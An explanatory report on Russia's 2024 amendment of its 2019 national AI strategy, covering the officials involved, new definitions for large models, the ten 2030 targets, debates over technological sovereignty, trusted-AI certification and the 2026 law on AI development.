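# Russia's 2024 revision of its national AI strategy and the officials behind it

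## The 2019 strategy and Putin's 2023 call to revise it

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019. Presidential Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024 rewrote much of the strategy, amending both the 2019 decree and the strategy attached to it, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a legal news notice. The state news agency TASS reported that the amendments ran to around 40 pages. The 2019 strategy therefore remains in force, heavily amended, and there is no separate "2024 strategy" in law.

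### What a presidential strategy does in Russian law

A strategy of this kind is a planning document that mainly affects the state itself. Its legal basis includes the 2014 federal law on strategic planning. In Decree No. 490, Putin ordered the government to approve the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", the budgeted programme that carries out the strategy, by 15 December 2019. The government also had to provide money in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030, though the decree did not specify an amount, and send the president a progress report each year.

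Paragraph 3 of the strategy makes it the basis for state programmes, regional programmes and the plans of state corporations and part-state companies, according to *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2024 revision seems to have tightened these obligations. Federal agencies must now draft strategies for their sectors, regional authorities must take the national strategy into account in their own documents, and state corporations and part-state companies must write strategies and send them to the Ministry of Economic Development, according to *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2024), mednet.ru's digest of AI law with a focus on health care.

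The strategy affects private developers much less directly. It offers them grants, data and trained staff but imposes few duties, so a government that wants something from a private firm usually has to attach a condition to funding or change the law. In January 2023, for example, Putin ordered the government to make modern technology, including AI, compulsory for businesses that receive federal subsidies. The certification scheme in the 2024 text is similarly voluntary for ordinary organisations but compulsory for operators of critical information infrastructure.

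The strategy may matter more to private firms over time than this suggests, because strategic documents influence later legislation. The legal scholar Дейнеко (2024), in *Контуры развития информационного законодательства в контексте документов стратегического развития Российской Федерации*, traces that influence in Russian information law back to the early 1990s.

### The strategy as approved in 2019

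The 2019 strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and that achieves results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes communications infrastructure, software, and processes for handling data. The definition is broad, but read strictly, its requirement for results comparable to human work would exclude a program that imitates conversation badly.

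The strategy had three goals: to raise the population's well-being and quality of life, to ensure national security and law and order, and to make the Russian economy competitive over the long term, with a leading world position in AI. CSET described the goals for 2024 and 2030 as qualitative; the revision added the numerical targets for 2030. The strategy gave a fairly positive account of Russia's position, citing strong schooling in mathematics and physics, student victories in international olympiads, good mobile networks, and domestic search engines and social networks that led their home market. It described Russian computer vision and language processing as having "high export potential".

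Seven principles bound everyone carrying out the strategy:

- Protection of human rights and freedoms, including the right to work and the chance to learn the skills that a digital economy requires.
- Security, meaning a ban on using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately, together with efforts to prevent and reduce other bad consequences.
- Transparency: AI whose workings and results people can explain, and equal access for users to information about the algorithms in a product.
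- Technological sovereignty.
- Integrity of the innovation cycle, which in practice means close contact between research and industry.
- "Reasonable thrift", an instruction to use and adapt existing policy measures first.
- Support for competition between Russian organisations.

The revised text has eleven principles. It replaces thrift with the effective use of AI and adds openness and accessibility, continuity, protection, and the reliability of source data.

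Several themes that commentators associate with the 2024 revision, including technological sovereignty, were already present in the 2019 strategy. The CSET translation describes this sovereignty as a necessary level of "self-sufficiency", but the Kremlin's Russian original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), uses *самостоятельность*, which is closer to independence. The strategy pursued it mainly by favoring domestic technology, without planning to make everything in Russia.

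The 2019 strategy also covered strong AI, which it defined as a system that can, like a person, solve varied tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. It contrasted this with the "weak" AI of the time, which could handle only narrow problems. It described strong AI as a hard scientific problem that would require the social sciences and humanities as well as engineering, and acknowledged that solving it could have negative consequences through the accompanying social and technological changes.

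The third theme was low trust. According to paragraph 8, neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, so people may doubt their results and overrule them. This lack of understanding is given as one reason for low trust in AI, which may hold the technology back. Opacity is treated here mostly as an obstacle to adoption, and less as a danger in itself.

Even the complaint about foreign dominance dates from 2019. The 2019 strategy stated in paragraph 16 that a few leading participants in the world market were putting up substantial barriers against everyone else. The amended text contains a nearly identical sentence.

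### Why Putin reopened the strategy

Two things had changed since 2019: the technology, and Russia's access to it.

The 2019 text mentions language processing only in a list with computer vision and speech recognition. By 2023 large language models, systems trained on very large amounts of text that can write and answer questions, had become the centre of the field. Putin said in November 2023 that such systems had become ubiquitous in a single year, TASS reported. According to details added in the revision and reproduced by mednet.ru, some models from 2022 had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and search companies were announcing products built on large models only weeks after the scientific papers appeared. Venture and direct investment in AI companies had reached $92 billion in 2022, 1.7 times the 2019 level. AI jobs made up 1% of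 published vacancies in Russia and 2% in the United States.

Access had worsened sharply. In the revised text, as TASS quotes it, the drafters attributed "new challenges" to the shift in the economic situation, the sanctions of "unfriendly countries" and other market changes in 2022–2023. They listed these problems:

- too little computing capacity;
- insufficient development of domestic AI solutions;
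- a shortage of skilled people and of innovative research;
- restricted access to foreign AI technology, along with other international barriers.

The strategy's 2022 baselines show roughly how large the first and third problems were. Russia's AI supercomputers had a combined peak capacity of 0.073 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and universities produced 3,048 AI graduates a year. The amended strategy also lists infrastructure first and research third among its objectives, whereas the 2019 version listed scientific research first and hardware fourth. List order is weak evidence of priority, but this change fits the complaint about computing.

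The shortage was harder to fix because Russia depended on imported hardware, and The Moscow Times (2023) reported that Western sanctions were keeping semiconductors and other computer parts out of the country. Weak adoption by government and legal barriers were part of the same set of problems, and Putin had issued orders on both in January 2023. One required federal and regional authorities to move towards management based on the automatic collection and analysis of data. Another required the government to change rules that hindered AI, including those on testing self-driving vehicles.

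The drafters' explanation for the restrictions on access, "unfair competition" by unfriendly states, is incomplete. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) traced the restrictions to the war in Ukraine, which led to the sanctions and, together with mobilisation, drove large numbers of educated Russians abroad. On that account, the shortages of specialists and hardware share a cause that an AI strategy can't remove.

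### The speech of 24 November 2023

Putin announced the revision at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow, where he shared the stage with German Gref, the head of Sberbank, a state-owned bank and one of Russia's main AI developers. He said a decree approving a new edition of the strategy would follow "shortly", with substantial amendments because the technology was moving so fast. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* lists the main promises, starting with broader fundamental and applied research on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and similar material) and large language models.

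Next, Putin asked the government, the AI Alliance (an association of large Russian companies) and the Russian Academy of Sciences to propose how to give Russian scientists access to existing and future supercomputers, with special terms for students and schoolchildren working on AI. He also wanted Russian supercomputer capacity to grow at least tenfold, which he called crucial for generative AI.

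According to www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench*, state money for research came on the condition that leading companies co-finance the work, test the results and turn them into products able to compete with the best in the world. Putin also asked for an AI training programme for the heads of large companies, government bodies and universities. It was to emphasise language and generative models and start in the first quarter of 2024. He also pressed parliament to pass amendments on experimental legal regimes, which let developers test new technology under special rules, and to increase liability for harm to health, life or property.

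Most foreign coverage led with Putin's warning about the West. In AP's translation, he called a foreign AI monopoly in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible." He argued partly on cultural grounds that developers train many systems on Western data for Western markets, so the systems carry Western ethics and norms to which Russia objects. An algorithm that uses only English-language data may treat Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist. In the retelling by Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), Putin called this "cancellation in the digital space." He wanted Russian models built on traditional values and the languages of Russia. He ruled out banning AI, arguing that development would continue elsewhere and leave Russia behind.

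Putin counted Russia among the few countries with their own generative models, naming Sberbank's GigaChat and Kandinsky and two products of the internet company Yandex, YandexGPT and Shedevrum. The claim was accurate, but GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* cited a count that raised doubts about how realistic the ambition was: the United States had 16 significant machine-learning systems, Britain eight, China three and Russia one.

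The other doubt was about money. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2023) accepted that every part of Putin's plan was necessary but argued that the whole was still insufficient. The Kremlin had allocated 5.2 billion roubles (about $57 million) to AI research for 2024, while the US government had allocated fifty times as much in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair to Russia because it leaves out corporate spending. According to Reuters, Gref told Putin in June 2023 that Sberbank earned around $3 billion a year from $1 billion of AI investment. If that is right, the bank's investment was about seventeen times the state's research allocation, which suggests that the co-financing condition was central to the funding plan.

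### From the first instructions to the signature

The revision was originally about AI adoption, not generative AI. In November 2022, at the previous AI Journey conference, Putin set the goal of mass introduction of AI across the economy, social services and public administration within the decade, TASS reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later. The instructions from that conference contain nothing on language models, and the order to amend the strategy concerns adoption. Generative AI entered the president's instructions on AI later in 2023. This change of subject may help explain why the decree came eight and a half months after the deadline for the first draft.

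- 29 January 2023: Putin approves the Kremlin's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023), a list of instructions. Item 5 orders the presidential administration, with the government and the AI Alliance, to prepare a draft decree amending the strategy by 1 June 2023.
- 19 July 2023: Putin meets the government. The resulting orders, which Interfax's *Putin orders faster implementation of AI in state corporations, public entities* (2023) reported on 7 September, include yearly federal funding for AI research centres, with an emphasis on large language models and generative AI. They also ask the government to consider benefits for Russian makers of supercomputer parts.
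- 24 November 2023: Putin promises the new edition at AI Journey.
- 15 February 2024: Putin signs Decree No. 124.

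## Generative AI, technological sovereignty and the 2030 targets

The amended strategy treats large AI models as a separate topic, which the 2019 version did not. It also sets ten numerical targets for 2030, which make it easier to check the strategy against results, although none measures the quality of Russian models.

### The new definitions

Evgeny Osadchuk (2025) paraphrases the new terms in a journal article on how scientists can use AI in their research. Osadchuk works for Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation whose AI working group took part in the revision. The main terms are:

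- Large foundation model: a model with at least one billion parameters that serves many different tasks.
- Large language model: a large model that can interpret and produce text.
- Large generative model: a large model that can interpret and produce text, images, video and similar data.
- Strong AI: a hypothetical AI that can solve varied tasks and adapt to new conditions as a human does.

The threshold of a billion parameters is low. Some models in 2022 already had a thousand times as many, so the category covers fairly small models as well as the most advanced ones. A law that Putin signed in July 2026 keeps the same minimum, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law also describes such models as performing many intellectual tasks at a human level, which is a much stricter test if courts read it literally.

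DataGuidance lists strong AI among the definitions added in 2024. The 2019 strategy had already made strong AI an aim of fundamental research but left it out of the list of formal terms. Osadchuk calls it an ideal that is out of reach for now.

The definition of AI changed slightly too. Betelin (2024), a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes the amended version in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта*. AI must now achieve results "comparable to or exceeding" those of human intellectual work, where the 2019 text had "at least comparable", but this makes no practical difference. The drafters also seem to have dropped self-learning from the examples of human abilities that AI imitates. This probably suits language models better, since most stop learning after release.

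### Support for developers and researchers

The change of subject is clearest in the research agenda. In the 2019 text, the priorities for fundamental research were imitating biological decision-making (the examples were a bee swarm and an anthill), algorithms that teach themselves and adapt to new tasks, and systems that break complex problems into parts. The revised strategy supports developing and adapting large foundation models, new methods of building them, and new architectures (the basic designs of the networks). Architecture research is attractive to a country short of chips because a more efficient design might produce a comparable model with less computing.

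Other kinds of support changed less. The 2019 strategy already promised developers and scientists discounted access to high-performance data centres. According to mednet.ru, the revised version includes grants, more money for AI development, training for specialists and their teachers, and an online listing of companies that develop AI.

The 2024 revision changed the approach to open libraries, which are collections of published algorithms that other developers can build on. The 2019 strategy proposed paying Russian specialists to join both Russian and international library projects, and projected that libraries led by Russian researchers would be in wide use around the world by 2024. The 2024 measures call for domestic open libraries and Russian repositories of data and AI solutions. This looks like a retreat from the international ambition, though a domestic library can still attract foreign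 users.

The strategy also supports existing and new AI research centres. Osadchuk counted twelve in late 2024, and undated slides from the Ministry of Economic Development show thirteen. Their work is more practical than the language on strong AI suggests. The "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry" centre at ITMO University uses computer vision to count windows and advertisements on buildings. It has also used generative models to calculate the properties of underground reservoirs about ten times faster. A centre at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow built a research assistant by further training open language models and connecting them to collections of patents and publications.

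### What technological sovereignty now covers

In May 2024 Betelin still described the sovereignty principle in almost the same words as the 2019 text. But the revision seems to have extended the preference for domestic technology, in the long term, to the hardware and software on which AI runs. The plans for domestic libraries and Russian repositories suggest this, as does a government order on health care from April 2024, two months after the decree. According to mednet.ru's summary, the order's goal for 2030 is a digital transformation of health care built on domestic information and communication technologies "ensuring technological sovereignty".

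The 2019 strategy already called for domestic hardware, but in a chapter on equipment, separate from the sovereignty principle. That chapter promised state support for Russian processors and for computers built mainly from Russian components. Russia was supposed to develop microprocessors that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency by 2024, and to open data centres that ran on them by 2030.

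The deadline for the microprocessors has passed, and Russian developers still blame their difficulties on a lack of advanced foreign chips, so it seems safe to conclude that Russia missed the goal. The tightened principle's preference for domestic hardware helps developers only if that hardware is good enough to choose over imports. Until it is, the state can either train sovereign models on imported chips or use domestic chips and accept weaker models.

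### The ten targets

The 2022 and 2030 figures below come from mednet.ru's summary of the amended strategy. The last column shows the steady yearly change needed over the eight years.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2030 | Implied yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined peak capacity of AI supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop | 39% |
| GDP gain from the use of AI | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles (cumulative) | not directly comparable |
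| AI development services sold | 12 billion roubles a year | 60 billion roubles a year | 22% |
| Russian papers at A* (top-ranked) AI conferences | 113 a year | 450 a year | 19% |
| Russian papers in top-quartile journals on the "White List", a Russian list of approved journals | 103 a year | 450 a year | 20% |
| University graduates in AI | 3,048 a year | 15,500 a year | 23% |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% | about 9 percentage points |
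| Public trust in AI | 55% | 80% | about 3 percentage points |
| Priority sectors with high readiness for AI | 12% | 95% | about 10 percentage points |
| Organisations' spending on adopting and using AI | 123 billion roubles a year | 850 billion roubles a year | 27% |

If growth is steady, by the end of 2026, the halfway point, Russia should have about 0.27 exaflops of AI supercomputing, around 6,900 AI graduates a year, and AI spending of about 320 billion roubles a year. These are our yardsticks, not official milestones, and actual growth could well come late.

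The 2030 GDP target adds up gains over several years, so it is wrong to compare it with the 0.2 trillion roubles and conclude that the gain will rise 56-fold. If the 0.2 trillion was the gain for 2022 alone and the total runs from 2022 to 2030, the yearly gain would have to grow by about 43% a year, reaching roughly 3.5 trillion roubles in 2030.

All ten indicators leave out something important:

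- **Computing.** Peak capacity shows what machines could do at full speed, not how much researchers use them or who gets access. It also depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic, since the same chip performs many more low-precision operations than high-precision ones. An exaflop on imported chips counts the same as an exaflop on Russian ones, so the indicator can't measure sovereignty.
- **GDP.** Nobody can observe this gain directly. Economists have to estimate what the economy would have produced without AI, and the answer depends on their assumptions.
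- **Services and spending.** These are totals in roubles, so inflation pushes them up unless statisticians adjust for it. Spending on a failed project counts as much as spending on a useful one. The targets also let the gap between the two widen, from ten times as much spending as services sold to fourteen times.
- **Papers.** The 2019 strategy asked for more citations as well as more papers. The new indicators count only papers.
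- **Graduates.** The number says little about the quality of their training, or about how many stay in Russia.
- **Skills.** Being able to use a chatbot and being able to build one are very different, and the headline percentage doesn't distinguish them.
- **Trust.** People may trust AI that doesn't deserve it.
- **Readiness.** A sector can be ready for AI and get little benefit from it.

The biggest omission from the targets is a measure of how good Russia's models are. Russia could hit every target while its language models fell further behind, or miss most of them with excellent models. The targets also don't measure what share of AI in Russia is domestic, which is odd for a strategy that puts so much weight on sovereignty.

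### What officials have measured

Measurements are much harder to find than targets. In 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced a survey of organisations and government bodies on how widely they used AI, according to a news page from HSE. It began on 19 August, and the government intended to calculate the strategy's indicators from the data. An early result was that more than 30% of regional executive bodies used AI in each of the three leading regions, Moscow Region, Khanty-Mansi and Yamalo-Nenets. This figure doesn't correspond to any of the ten targets.

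HSE has also studied how AI was developing and spreading in Russia, and *Искусственный интеллект в России* (Gokhberg, Turovets, Vishnevsky and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. The study ran from 2022 to 2024, so it is more informative about the starting point than about 2025 or 2026.

The boldest claim of progress concerns the economy. On 14 May 2024 Dmitry Chernyshenko, then a candidate for deputy prime minister, said that AI had already had an economic effect of more than 1 trillion roubles, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. This is hard to square with the strategy's baseline of 0.2 trillion for 2022. There are a few ways to read it:

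- If he meant the gain for a single year, it had grown at least fivefold since 2022.
- If he meant a running total from the start of 2022, AI must have added some 0.8 trillion roubles in the sixteen and a half months after that year ended. This is nearly three times the 2022 rate, and would put Russia almost a year ahead of the steady path to 11.2 trillion.
- He may have meant something other than GDP, such as companies' own estimates of savings and extra revenue.

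The last reading seems most likely to us, but TASS doesn't explain the method behind the claim, so the claim isn't good evidence of progress towards the target. Betelin's article, which the Academy's journal accepted two days before Chernyshenko spoke, reported that there was practically no data on the economic effect of AI.

A more recent figure from Sberbank is easy to mistake for a contribution to GDP. In Kommersant's *Россия по причине ограничений научилась делать суверенный ИИ* (2026), Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy head, called the GDP target difficult but achievable. He then said that AI agents could save between 12 trillion and just over 40 trillion roubles in payroll costs, by the bank's own calculations. Even the lower figure exceeds the whole target, but payroll savings add to GDP only if the workers go on to produce something else, as Vedyakhin expects them to.

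Chernyshenko repeated the 11.2 trillion target on 27 November 2026, according to Prime's *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России* (2026). Prime's article contains no figure for Russia's progress toward it. He also said that the government would update the strategy, as Putin had proposed the day before. Both men spoke of a strategy running to 2036, six years beyond the 2019 and 2024 texts, so the targets may change before anyone can judge them.

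### How far behind Russian models are

No official indicator covers model quality, so the available estimates come mostly from Sberbank. According to Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*, Vedyakhin told an earlier AI Journey conference, apparently the one in December 2024, that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China. In October 2026 Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI work, estimated that Russia trailed Chinese models by about six months and the best American ones by about twelve. He told Vesti, in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), that the lag was "not fatal" and that its main cause was access to advanced chips.

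If the two executives' figures are right, the gap with China has stayed about the same and the gap with the United States has grown. We wouldn't put much weight on this trend, because neither executive gave test results to support the figures. Sberbank also has an incentive to understate the gaps so that customers think its models are competitive, and to overstate them so that the state helps with computing.

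German Gref, the head of the bank, was more pessimistic than Frolov. In September 2026 he also estimated a six-month lag behind Chinese models, but said he feared it would persist, as Govorit Moskva reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He reasoned that the winners are now those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing. If he is right, a chip shortage both delays each model and reduces the number of ideas researchers can try.

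Participants at an information security conference later that month were even more pessimistic, expecting the gap with the United States and China to widen for lack of computing power, according to BFM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed with Gref that developing Russian AI was very hard in current conditions, so people from both of Russia's best-known AI developers have said this in public.

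### Is sovereignty feasible, and is it worth the cost?

Vedyakhin argued for sovereignty on the grounds that Russia can build smaller, cleverer models suited to its own market and doesn't need to match American data centres. He compared these models to Meta's Llama and said they would handle Russian culture better than systems trained mainly in English, giving the example of a model that misunderstands the names of local dishes. He also expected light regulation to give Russia an advantage over Europe and China.

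Frolov also argues that following the leaders saves money, because Russian developers can optimise methods that others have already tried. He thinks Sberbank does some things a hundred times more cheaply. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a large model is affordable, citing experts who put the cost of developing Sberbank's largest model at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–70 million. But an argument for following cheaply is hard to reconcile with the strategy's goal of a leading world position. The Ministry of Economic Development's slides are more modest, placing Russia alongside India, Japan and others among the countries trying to catch up with the United States and China.

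Much of the disagreement is about what should count as sovereign. Frolov told Vesti that Sberbank publishes its flagship models openly, so any engineer can check that they are "fully Russian". An engineer can inspect a published model's design, but that doesn't show whether Russia could train the next one if it lost access to foreign chips. If sovereignty requires only Russian-designed models, Russia already has it. It is a long way from being able to train them without foreign chips, the stronger standard that the long-term preference for domestic hardware implies.

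Sovereignty also has a third meaning. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that the July 2026 law puts domestic models under state control. Independence from foreign suppliers doesn't bring independence from the Russian state.

Betelin questions whether Russia should be building all this. He proposes economic efficiency as the main criterion. Russia would compare the cost of solving each class of practical problems with AI and with existing methods, and develop domestic AI only where it costs less. He presented the argument to the Academy's presidium in March 2024, a month after the decree.

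His evidence is mostly about disappointing adoption. Industrial companies told a government-backed centre that AI had failed to identify the colours of wires and cables even on the simplest products. Federal executive bodies had spent 19.1 billion roubles on AI since 2019. Of this, 59% went on equipment and software, 29% on research and only 12% on developing AI solutions. The centre's report contained no data on what the research and development had achieved. This shows why a spending target is a poor measure of success, though it doesn't prove that the money was wasted.

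The rest of his argument is weaker. Betelin also wants Russia to replace foreign neural network designs, including the transformer behind modern language models, with domestic ones that are mathematically proven to be stable. That could be extremely expensive and might well fail his own efficiency test. His finding that AI in Russian industry and federal government had produced nothing comparable to human intellectual work covers 2019–2023, before most of the recent progress in the field. These objections don't undermine the cost comparison, which would be a useful addition to the ten indicators.

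Some officials seem to be moving towards Betelin's emphasis on practical use, though not towards his conclusions. Speaking at the same event as Gref, Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, said that how people use a model was becoming much more important than making it larger. Putin's November 2026 proposal has a similar focus. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026), he wants the next version of the strategy to reorganise management, production and social services so that people and autonomous systems can work together.

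## How the revised strategy treats AI safety and trust

The revised strategy uses the language of safety and trust for at least three different aims. The Russian word *безопасность* adds to the confusion, because it means both "safety" and "security". The aims are:

- protecting people from harm, such as a wrong diagnosis;
- protecting the state, its infrastructure and its data, for example from an attack on a power grid;
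- raising public confidence in AI, which has its own numerical target.

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. A hospital might protect its patient records perfectly and still use software that misreads scans, and its patients might trust the software anyway.

### Trusted AI technologies and certification

The 2024 revision created a legal category, trusted AI technologies, that covers the first two aims and uses the language of the third. The strategy defines them as technologies that meet security standards, that are developed with regard to objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and whose use cannot harm people, violate their basic rights, or damage the interests of society and the state.

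Read literally, the definition is impossible to meet, because every diagnostic or driving system makes some mistakes and so none can rule out harm. Whoever writes the standards will have to decide which errors are acceptable in which setting before the definition can be used.

"Trusted" in this sense describes the technology, regardless of what the public thinks of it. Engineers tend to use the word even more narrowly. Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Institute for System Programming at the Russian Academy of Sciences, equated trustedness with *безопасность* ("safety" or "security") in a footnote to his January 2025 slides on trusted systems.

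According to mednet.ru, one of the strategy's eight objectives is to make trusted AI technologies compulsory wherever the use of AI could damage Russia's security. This plausibly covers a power grid or a defence plant. It is much less clear that it covers harm to individuals, such as people wrongly refused loans by a bank's software.

The strategy plans to give public bodies infrastructure for trusted AI on GosTech, the state's shared platform for digital services, along with standard solutions that one central developer builds and distributes. It also calls for a minimum standard for using AI in federal bodies, though this is only "recommended." Abroad, it envisages a "single space" of trusted AI technologies with Russia in the leading role.

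The strategy's main way of checking AI safety and trust is certification, which is compulsory only for operators of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health care depend. Firms outside those sectors can skip certification unless their customers insist on it. The requirement for operators is the closest the strategy comes to an enforceable safety duty, but further rules are still needed to define what the certifier tests, what counts as a pass, and what happens to an operator that uses an uncertified product.

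### Two sets of principles

The 2024 revision increased the number of the strategy's principles for developing and using AI from seven to eleven. Two of the four added principles bear directly on safety: protection (*защищённость*, a word that usually refers to resistance to attack) and the reliability of source data. Data reliability matters because a model trained on wrongly labelled examples will repeat the errors.

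Point 51(10) adds a separate set of seven principles for the people who write AI regulation:

- Security.
- A humanistic approach, which treats human rights and freedoms as the highest value.
- Respect for human autonomy and free will.
- Non-discrimination.
- A risk-based approach, which normally means stricter rules for more dangerous uses.
- Responsibility. People may not delegate morally responsible choices to AI, including any decision that could affect life or health. Liability for everything an AI system does always rests with a person or a legal entity.
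- Expert assessment, so that AI specialists evaluate draft rules.

The responsibility principle is the most specific of these and the hardest to apply. A self-driving car makes decisions that affect life and health every time it brakes, yet Putin ordered the government in January 2023 to remove obstacles to testing such cars. The principle probably allows far more delegation than its wording suggests; otherwise, the state is promoting a technology that its own strategy rules out.

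The two lists overlap, with security and human rights in both. In a 2024 commentary, Petrochenkov criticised the text for stating its principles twice and for using "security" in two senses, though he viewed the revision broadly favourably. The repetition is fairly harmless, since one list is for those who carry out the strategy and the other for those who draft laws. The double meaning is a bigger problem because the duty to use trusted AI depends on what "security" means.

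### How the rules would apply to a hospital

If a public hospital buys a system that marks possible tumours in chest scans for a radiologist, most of the strategy's rules relate to that system, but few specify what the hospital must do.

Russian law treats health care as a critical sector, so a hospital that runs its own information systems is probably an operator of critical information infrastructure and would need a certified product. But the strategy sets no minimum accuracy for certification, and a certificate could cover only cybersecurity.

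On the narrow reading, the duty to use trusted AI would apply more readily to a hospital's data than to its diagnoses. The theft of a million patient records might well damage Russia's security as well as harm patients, whereas a missed tumour harms only the patient.

**Delegation.** The radiologist makes the final decision, so the arrangement looks lawful. It also matches the government's April 2024 plan for digital health care, in which AI highlights areas of interest for medical staff. The hospital would breach the principle if it let the software send patients home without a doctor's review. The case is harder to judge if a tired radiologist accepts nearly every suggestion after a few seconds, because a human still formally decides and the principle doesn't specify how carefully they must check.

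Under the principle, someone is always liable, but it doesn't determine whether that is the doctor, the hospital or the developer. An August 2020 government concept for regulating AI and robotics, summarised by mednet.ru, already listed liability for harm to patients as a barrier to medical AI. It attributed this to the lack of any legal list of cases in which AI may take a decision fully or in part.

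The system might perform worse on women or some ethnic groups. The non-discrimination principle makes lawmakers responsible for preventing this, but it doesn't require the hospital to measure error rates by group.

A harmed patient would therefore get little help from the strategy in court and would have to rely on ordinary health and civil law. Medical-device rules are more concrete, but the 2020 concept identified two problems with them. It was unclear whether apps and chatbots counted as medical devices that need state registration, and there was no registration procedure suited to software that developers update often.

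### Loss of control and dangerous capabilities

Much of the international debate on AI safety is about whether people could lose control of the most advanced models, whether those models could help someone build a weapon, and how developers should test them before release. The mednet.ru digest of the revised strategy covers its objectives, measures and principles but includes nothing on these subjects. This is good evidence that they aren't central to the strategy, but a digest can leave things out, so it is weaker evidence that the strategy never mentions them.

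The ban on delegating moral choices is the nearest equivalent. It usefully restricts what people may hand over to a machine, but it doesn't address a system that exceeds those limits on its own. The 2020 concept came closer, calling for AI to remain under human control, for a ban on harm to people "on the initiative" of AI systems, and for the prevention of unlawful manipulation of human behaviour. However, it ran only to 2024, and it too set out principles without specifying tests.

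The 2019 strategy's warning about strong AI concerned disruption, such as lost jobs, more than a system that resists correction. The digest shows no safety measure specific to strong AI in the 2024 revision. The revised strategy does provide for research that forecasts the development of AI and its social and ethical aspects, and it requires officials to take the results into account. This research could alert officials to risks from advanced AI if the researchers chose to study them.

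### The institutions

The strategy provides for an interdepartmental council on the safe use of AI, attached to the government commission on digital development. Its remit is broad enough to include hospitals, state databases and, in principle, advanced models. The April 2024 digest describes the council as a body to be set up, which is evidence of a plan but not of any meetings or decisions.

Technical work has a firmer base, because the Institute for System Programming has had a research centre for trusted AI since 2021, three years before the revision. Avetisyan's slides help explain why a software institute would take on this job. Modern programs grow quickly, rarely run in isolation and draw heavily on open-source code, and an AI system also depends on processors, an operating system and development tools. A flaw or a deliberate backdoor in any of these layers could compromise the whole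 system. Securing these layers is valuable, especially for a country that relies on foreign components, but it addresses only part of the problem, because even perfectly secure code can run a model that gives bad medical advice.

### From a draft ban to the 2026 law

In April 2025 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, was discussing a draft law that would have gone much further than the strategy. It would have banned AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable when neural networks cause harm, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security* (2025). Deputy Andrey Svintsov wanted to start with compulsory labelling of AI content.

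The Ministry of Digital Development took a softer approach that August with a draft concept for regulating AI to 2030. PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025) described it as a set of principles for future laws, without specific regulatory proposals. The draft kept the principle of human autonomy and the ban on harming people, and added a principle of preventing "anthropomorphization", or treating AI as if it were human.

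Parliament passed a different law, on support for AI development, in July 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development wrote the first version, and the government revised it heavily. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) described the rewritten bill as milder than the earlier one. Deputies then approved it in all three readings within two days, as CNews reported in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Vesti in September that the law introduces no bans, so it does not include the idea of prohibiting the riskiest systems.

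The law creates two privileged categories of large foundation model. A sovereign model must be entirely Russian. A national model may build on open-source components, including foreign ones, as long as a Russian company determines its essential characteristics. Both must keep their data in Russia.

Sovereign and national models must also pass a check that they conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government will set. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, parliament's newspaper, presented this as a duty on developers of large models generally. But the provisions that linux.org.ru, a Russian programmers' site, quoted in *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026) apply the check only to models seeking sovereign or national status. The difference may be smaller in practice, because state support and access to sensitive sectors depend on that status.

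The values check is a strange centrepiece for AI safety. It could catch a model that gives illegal advice, which would be a real benefit, but it could also filter out political opinions that the state dislikes. Neither result would show whether the model is accurate, resists attack or has dangerous abilities, and the rest of the law does little to fill that gap. Its liability article is very general and leaves the details to other legislation, and its labelling provisions are about giving people a way to mark audiovisual material as AI-made.

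The threshold of one billion parameters is also a poor measure of safety risk. Size is a rough guide to how capable a general-purpose model is, but a small specialised model can do serious harm in a high-stakes setting. Many image-recognition networks are far smaller than the threshold, so the law might well not apply to the hospital's tumour detector.

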